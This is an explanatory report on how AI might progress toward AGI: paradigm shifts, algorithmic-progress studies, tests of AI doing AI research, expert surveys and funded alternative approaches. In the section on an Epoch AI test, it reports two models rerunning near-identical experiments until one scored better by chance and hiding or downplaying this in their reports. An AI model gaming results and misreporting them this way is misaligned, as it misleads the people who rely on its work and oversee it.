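### What DeepMind counts as a paradigm shift

*From AGI to ASI* describes four ways AI might progress from AGI to superintelligence, meaning systems more capable than large organizations of people. The four, which could operate together, are more scaling, paradigm shifts, large groups of cooperating agents, and AI that improves its successors.

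DeepMind's researchers define a paradigm shift strictly. If many researchers are already working on a problem with frontier-scale models, they call progress on it an evolution of the current paradigm. This covers continual learning, much longer memory, and training agents to make reliable decisions. They reserve "paradigm shift" for more dramatic changes, such as completely new architectures or optimization procedures, and their examples include RL-based pretraining and explicit world models. They would therefore not count the arrival of continual learning as a paradigm shift, though others might.

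This difference also helps reconcile two of DeepMind's statements. In an April 2025 paper, quoted in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind says AGI might outthink humans by 2030*, DeepMind researchers saw no fundamental barrier that would stop AI at human level under the current paradigm, "broadly interpreted". *From AGI to ASI* reports a fairly broad consensus that pretraining followed by fine-tuning, which produces a model with frozen weights, is not enough even for AGI. Both can be true if the additions AGI needs count as evolutions of the current paradigm. *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a Russian news report on an essay by Tim Genewein, the DeepMind paper's first author, describes that as unsettled, with researchers disagreeing about whether existing architectures can be developed far enough to learn continually, model the world and form fundamentally new concepts.

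DeepMind's researchers expect a true paradigm shift when the current approach reaches its limits, and they consider its timing and effects nearly impossible to predict. They also report that over the past year, midtraining and post-training have started to use as much computing power as general pretraining, or more. The balance between the two methods has therefore changed a great deal, though neither has replaced the other.

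### How much progress came from a few large changes

If most progress comes from many small improvements, the field could go a long way without a new paradigm, and a long wait for one would matter less than if most progress came from rare, large improvements. Two studies of language-model pretraining tried to measure which is the case and reached different answers.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) collected test results for more than 200 models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a formula in which a model's loss depends on its size and data, and better methods make both count for more each year. They found that the computing power needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. From 2014 to 2023, better methods produced a 22,000-fold gain. Computing power itself grew about a million-fold, so it contributed somewhat more.

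These figures are rough. The 90 percent interval for the halving time runs from about 2 to 22 months, and a halving every 22 months would give only a 30-fold gain over the same nine years. Ho and colleagues also observed no gain as large as 22,000-fold between any two models in their data.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with and without particular algorithmic changes and measured how much computing power each change saved. Most saved less than half. Even with generous estimates for changes they could not test, the combined saving at small scale was less than 100-fold.

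They attribute the gap to improvements that save more computing power as models grow. Suppose an old design and a new one start out equal, and each tenfold increase in computing power removes 15 percent of the remaining avoidable loss with the old design and 20 percent with the new one. After one tenfold increase, the old design needs about 2.4 times as much computing power to match the new one. After six, it needs about 170 times as much.

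The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from about 8-fold at one level of loss to 29-fold at a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to the training runs of 2023.

| Change | Estimated saving in computing power at 2023 scale | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
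| All other changes in the estimate | 2.6-fold | 12% |

The second row refers to DeepMind's 2022 correction of OpenAI's advice to use most additional computing power for larger models. Developers had been following that advice, but DeepMind found that the amount of training data should grow as fast as model size.

The two studies disagree most about the Transformer. *Algorithmic progress in language models* credits it with about a fifth of the gains, or nearly two years of ordinary progress, while the later study puts its share at 72 percent. The later study has better evidence that the advantage grows with scale, because it ran the comparison. But its largest Transformer had only 29 million weights, and the figure of 352 depends on extending a curve far beyond the experiments. *From AGI to ASI* favors the view that small changes accumulate, so the question remains open.

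Both studies cover only pretraining and end in 2023. Gundlach and colleagues cite a separate estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. By that measure, RL on language models was a substantial change, but a smaller one than the Transformer.

Their work also implies that a method that will matter most in large models can look ordinary in small ones, or even worse than the existing method. The modest results of putting RL into the pretraining of small models therefore neither rule out RL in pretraining as the next paradigm nor support it. Only an expensive experiment could settle the question.

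### Whether AI researchers will change the pattern

Human researchers made all the paradigm changes so far. If AI systems take over much of the work, the past rate of change may no longer be a guide to the future rate. Pachocki, writing for OpenAI, thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. He bases this on the sudden run of results in mathematics. He concedes that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does, but says it also has a long history of simple ideas that everyone missed for years. The backgammon program and AlexNet both fit that description, since much of what made them work was already known.

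In a test by the research group Epoch AI, Owen and Bye (2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*) asked two models to invent a post-training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The human method, from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), resembles Shenfeld and colleagues' self-distillation in that a copy of the model acts as teacher. But the teacher is given an explanation of a failed attempt, such as a program's error message, instead of a worked demonstration.

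Each model had 3,000 processor-hours for experiments and no internet access. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain after adjusting for its slower training, or 35 percent on a generous reading, apparently by adapting earlier methods. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and hid or played this down in their reports. Newer models with prior knowledge of the human method did better but still fell short of it, which suggests that the models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

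The test involved one invention, which Epoch chose from ideas that had succeeded. Most human researchers might also fail to match a particular successful paper on demand. But AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes similar weaknesses. Agents spent six days on two research questions from unpublished papers, and the original authors rejected both results. The agents proposed some impressive directions but dropped their most ambitious aims within a day, and they stopped with more than half of one budget unspent. The reviewers knew they were judging AI-written papers, which may have made them stricter.

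AI systems do better when they can measure success quickly. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), a program repeatedly asked models for ideas, tested them and kept the best. It found a post-training method that scored 69.4 percent, against 48.0 for a standard one, and cut the time for a small pretraining run from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. But it soon found fewer good new ideas. When the researchers used RL to train the model that wrote the ideas, its average idea improved but its best ideas did not, because it settled on simple ones. Many of the pass@k experiments also improved average results without improving the best ones. This limit matters more in the search for a new paradigm, which needs only one exceptional idea.

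Newer models are also becoming more inventive on such tasks. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that, in a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible, two earlier models mostly shortened the training schedule of a known solution, while Fable introduced new ideas. Prime Intellect runs agents on a similar contest with a small GPT model, where the winning improvements change how each error adjusts the weights. These are advances in method, but they all improve an existing kind of training.

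Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* leaves open whether automated research will merely speed up work on generative AI or change the nature of AI. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) warns that AI may produce a flood of incremental results and make conceptual revolutions rarer, because developers optimize it to work within existing frameworks. The mathematical proofs of 2026 do little to ease this concern, since a proof settles a question that somebody has already posed. At OpenAI, agents still rarely do high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). The company announced in September 2026 that it had an automated research intern that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, and it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

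If AI doubled the rate of paradigm changes, the chance of another within five years would rise from 39 to 63 percent. Whether it could do so depends partly on how large an experiment must be to reveal a better method. The Transformer's advantage was already about 8-fold in Gundlach and colleagues' small models, so agents running thousands of small experiments might well have noticed it. The better balance between model size and data made little difference until models were much larger, so even with more researchers, human or AI, someone would still have had to train those larger models.

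## What researchers predict and what investors have funded

Few organizations can afford experiments large enough to test a new paradigm. Everyone else has to rely partly on expert opinion, from surveys or the predictions of well-known researchers. Funding decisions also reflect investors' opinions about which approaches will work.

### The AAAI survey of 2025

Skeptics often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, in which 76 percent of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The results appeared in March 2025 in a study led by 24 experienced researchers (AAAI 2025).

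The survey had 475 respondents. About two-thirds worked mainly in academia and 19 percent in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. About 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning and 31 percent those on embodied AI, which covers robots and other systems that act in the physical world. If the share for AGI was between these two, the 76 percent figure is based on answers from about 150 to 260 people, not 475. The people who answered on a topic were also unusually interested in it. For example, 74 percent of those who answered on embodied AI called it relevant to their own research.

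The phrase "current AI approaches" doesn't name any method, so respondents had to decide what it covered. A strict reading includes RL, because OpenAI had already released its first reasoning model and the study describes RLHF as part of modern fine-tuning. But some respondents may have thought mainly of larger pretraining runs, which is what "scaling" had usually meant until then. The Decoder reported the result as skepticism about language models, although the question was broader.

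The words "scaling up" matter even more. Someone who expects AGI to come from today's models plus a way to keep learning should also answer "unlikely", because adding a method is not scaling. The panel saw the lack of continual learning and of a structured memory for past events as shortcomings of current systems. *From AGI to ASI* classes such additions as evolutions of the current paradigm and says AGI will require some of them. A person could therefore agree with the 76 percent and still expect no paradigm shift.

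The question also combines two doubts that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) separates: whether more computing power and data will keep improving models, and whether the abilities gained this way are enough for general intelligence. OpenAI's falling loss in 2026 is relevant to the first doubt but does little to settle the second.

Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports that most respondents thought neural networks alone would not reach human-level intelligence and wanted to add symbolic AI, the older approach based on explicit rules. In AAAI's questions on reasoning, 62 percent estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic. Later results have counted against this view. The systems that proved open conjectures in 2026 used neural networks to find the proofs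 and symbolic programs to check them.

### Surveys and panels of 2026

The news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers between October 1 and 9, 2026, whether current methods were enough to reach AGI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4 percent thought AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2 percent thought current methods might be enough, and 19.4 percent thought they were enough.

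The difference between 76 and 52 percent does not show that skepticism fell, because different people answered different questions in the two surveys. A "fundamental breakthrough" is a stronger requirement than something beyond scaling. Even if Cybernews had chosen its 103 researchers at random, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points.

The answers are also hard to reconcile. In the same poll, 22.3 percent (about 23 people) said that AGI already exists, but only about 20 people said that current methods are enough to build it, so at least three thought that AGI exists without saying that current methods suffice. They may have counted a recent advance as the breakthrough, or they may not have considered the two questions together.

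The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is better for measuring change because it surveys the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results for April and May 2026. To meet LEAP's demanding definition of AGI, a commercial system must outperform 90 percent of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90 percent of their useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as a person.

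The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, gave 2047.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, which leaves out the 20 percent chance that it does not. Including that chance lowers the probability of AGI by 2039 from 25 percent to about 20 percent. The overall probability reaches 50 percent when the probability conditional on arrival this century reaches 62.5 percent, which happens sometime between 2050 and 2065 in the experts' forecasts.

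In the summer of 2025, LEAP panelists first predicted AI's effect on society by 2040, using a scale on which credit cards rate 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Over nine months, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. Most panelists hardly changed their ratings, though they gave their new answers before the largest mathematical results of 2026.

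Two of the panel's forecasts can already be checked. In the first, LEAP asked how long a software task AI would complete 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026. When the survey opened on April 20, the figure was 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast 3.4. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. The median expert also gave even odds that the figure would reach eight hours by 2030. METR estimated in November that time horizons measured at 50 percent success were doubling every 3.6 months. If the 80 percent figure grew at the same rate after May, it passed eight hours in about October 2026.

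The second forecast concerned the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or help solve one by 2040. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is about a 6 percent chance each year. Panelists who gave low odds often said that these problems need deep conceptual breakthroughs, which they doubted the current paradigm could produce. More optimistic panelists mentioned the Navier–Stokes problem as a good candidate. An OpenAI model solved it in 2026.

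Both forecasts were too slow, which is some reason to think 2050 is too late as well. But AGI as LEAP defines it would have to work across every desk job, including those that depend on knowledge of a particular company. Tests of software and mathematics are weak evidence of how soon AI will manage that.

### Forecasts that AGI is close

Other groups expect powerful AI much sooner, but they don't all predict the same thing. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares LEAP with two of them. One is the *State of AI Report*, which the investor Nathan Benaich has published every year since 2018. The other is the AI Futures Project, whose forecasters wrote the scenario "AI 2027". The table also includes the project's newer forecast, from its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 10, 2026.

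| Forecast | What will arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AI that outperforms most professionals at nearly all desk work, at limited cost | 2050, if it arrives this century |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | AI that can take over an AI company's coding | 2028, according to Daniel Kokotajlo |
| *State of AI Report*, October 2026 | "AGI", with no definition | 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |

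Benaich grades the report's predictions a year later. Of the ten from 2025, two came true, five came partly true and three failed. Lee objects that nobody can grade "AGI 2027" the same way, because the report doesn't define AGI.

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecast by more than the difference in dates. The November date for AI replacing the best researchers is earlier than Kokotajlo's April date for AI taking over a company's coding, which is an easier achievement. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

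The AI Futures Project bases its forecast on AI speeding up AI research. If AI systems soon do most of that research, they could reach AGI by improving current methods or by discovering new ones. The forecast could therefore be right even if AGI requires a new paradigm, as some researchers expect.

Leaders of AI companies have made looser predictions. In early 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that systems that "start to point to AGI" were coming into view, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought that human-level AI could arrive as early as 2026. Fortune (2025) reported that many researchers dismissed such claims as marketing. Altman's statement is too vague to grade. Amodei's gives only an earliest date, so a much later arrival would not prove it wrong. By the end of 2026, AI had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, which fits Amodei's expectations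 far better than those of most skeptics. It still lacked the lasting learning that some definitions of AGI require.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more specific in the spring of 2026. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports his estimate that the field is 70 to 80 percent of the way to AGI. He expects it to get there within a couple of years, by about 2028, with AI that is still uneven but can do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. The percentage adds little, because nobody knows whether the last 20 percent is as difficult as the first.

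The same article quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who argued in October 2025 that the gains from scaling had begun to fade. A few months later, OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall about seven times faster. Marcus could reply that much of the fall came from better methods rather than scale, but the models kept improving.

### Forecasts that something else is needed

Ilya Sutskever made two of the best-known predictions on this side. In December 2024 he told the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that pretraining as the field knew it would end, because there is only one internet to learn from. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites an estimate that models will use up the supply of high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. In November 2025 Sutskever told Patel that the age of scaling was over and that an age of research had returned, this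 time with large computers.

If the first prediction meant that pretraining would stop producing large gains, OpenAI's 2026 results count against it. The evidence for the second is stronger, since Brockman and Pachocki both credit long-term research for much of that improvement. But Sutskever expected research to find something beyond the current approach, and this research improved pretraining instead.

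Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, takes a position between the two camps. In December 2025 he said AGI was one or two AlphaGo-scale breakthroughs away, according to toiyeu-ai's *Roadmap to AGI*. A month later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he called today's systems "nowhere near" human-level AGI, as Fortune (2026) reported. The two statements are compatible if each breakthrough is very large, but breakthroughs are hard to count. AlphaGo combined methods that already existed. If a similar combination now let language models learn continually, people would disagree about whether it was a breakthrough or good engineering.

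Yann LeCun went further at Davos and said that language models will never reach humanlike intelligence. Results so far can't refute that claim, but he has also made predictions that are easier to test. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would not learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. ChatGPT could answer such questions within a year. The prediction failed because text contained more about the physical world than LeCun expected. Text may still not contain enough to control a robot, as Gemini's poor first results in SIMA 2's games suggest.

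Sutton predicts that agents learning from experience will overtake language models, but he gives no date. By December 2026 they had not done so in language or mathematics, where the leading systems were still pretrained on human text. But RL has become a much larger part of training since Sutton and Silver wrote about an era of experience in April 2025. Their forecast of more learning from experience has therefore come partly true, though within pretrained language models, which Sutton wanted to replace.

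### Companies built on another approach

Several prominent critics have started companies to test their views. The best documented is Ineffable Intelligence, which David Silver runs in London. *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of about $5 billion. This was Europe's largest-ever first funding round. Investors include Nvidia, Google and a British state fund, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *AI slaat verkeerde weg in, zegt toponderzoeker (en dit is zijn oplossing)*.

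Silver wants to build a "superlearner" that discovers knowledge by trial and error without first studying billions of human examples. In Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*, Silver compares human data to a fossil fuel that provided a wonderful shortcut, and self-taught systems to a renewable energy source. The plan builds on the agents that Silver and Sutton proposed in 2025, as The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* explains.

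In September 2026 Ineffable confirmed that it had hired six more cofounders. Three of them, Chris Apps, Wojciech Czarnecki and Junhyuk Oh, worked with Silver on AlphaStar. Oh, who will lead RL, also led the 2025 work in which a machine discovered its own learning rule. Few teams know more about RL, but AlphaStar played very poorly when it trained without human games. To avoid the same problem, Ineffable will need agents that explore better, or simulated worlds in which early success is easier.

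The company has plenty of computing power to test its approach. In June 2026 it chose Google Cloud to supply Nvidia's Vera Rubin processors. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that the company still had no product. For now, the evidence for its approach comes from the work Silver and the others did at DeepMind.

LeCun's AMI Labs is pursuing world models that predict abstract representations instead of words or pixels. Welingelichte Kringen names it and Recursive Superintelligence, another new company, as rivals of Ineffable that are attracting hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The best experimental support for LeCun's approach is still V-JEPA 2, which dates from his time at Meta. It gives investors a reason to back AMI Labs, but their investment in the company did not fund it.

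Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 to look for approaches beyond current language models. It raised $1 billion that September and another $2 billion in April 2025, at a reported valuation of $32 billion. The company has said very little about its method. At launch, it said safe superintelligence would be its only product, so the lack of earlier products is not evidence of how much progress it has made.

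Jerry Tworek's Core Automation is working on continual learning. According to The Decoder, Tworek thinks such fundamental research is no longer possible at a company as commercial as OpenAI. Even if he is right about OpenAI, Google still does some of this research. Its researchers developed Dreamer 4 and Hope, the model whose weights update at several speeds.

### What the money and the stakes reveal

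Investors can back a company they expect to fail. Suppose Ineffable would be worth $500 billion if Silver succeeded and nothing otherwise. A 1 percent chance of success would then justify a valuation of $5 billion, ignoring later funding rounds and the time investors have to wait. The investment therefore shows that some people consider a self-taught superintelligence possible and enormously valuable, but not that they consider it likely.

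Some investors would benefit whichever approach succeeds. Google trains Gemini by pretraining and RL, but it also owns part of, and rents computers to, a company that rejects this approach. Nvidia sells processors to both sides. Far more money has gone into the present course than into the alternatives, and Fortune put spending on it at hundreds of billions of dollars in 2025. That spending is weak evidence that the present course will lead to AGI, because much of it pays for products that people already use, and a method can be profitable without leading to AGI.

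The researchers have stakes too. Altman, Amodei and Brockman raise money for companies that use the present approach, while Silver, LeCun, Sutskever and Tworek raise it for alternatives. Several of them, though, held their opinions before they founded their companies, and seem to have founded the companies because of those opinions. Silver defended the power of reward in 2021, five years before leaving DeepMind, and Sutskever was still at OpenAI in 2023 when he told Patel that another paradigm would probably follow.

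Hassabis's caution about language models may deserve extra weight because it undersells Gemini, DeepMind's main product. But he has also suggested that world models could have their own "ChatGPT moment", and DeepMind makes some of the leading ones. Even at DeepMind, some researchers think language models can go much further than he expects.
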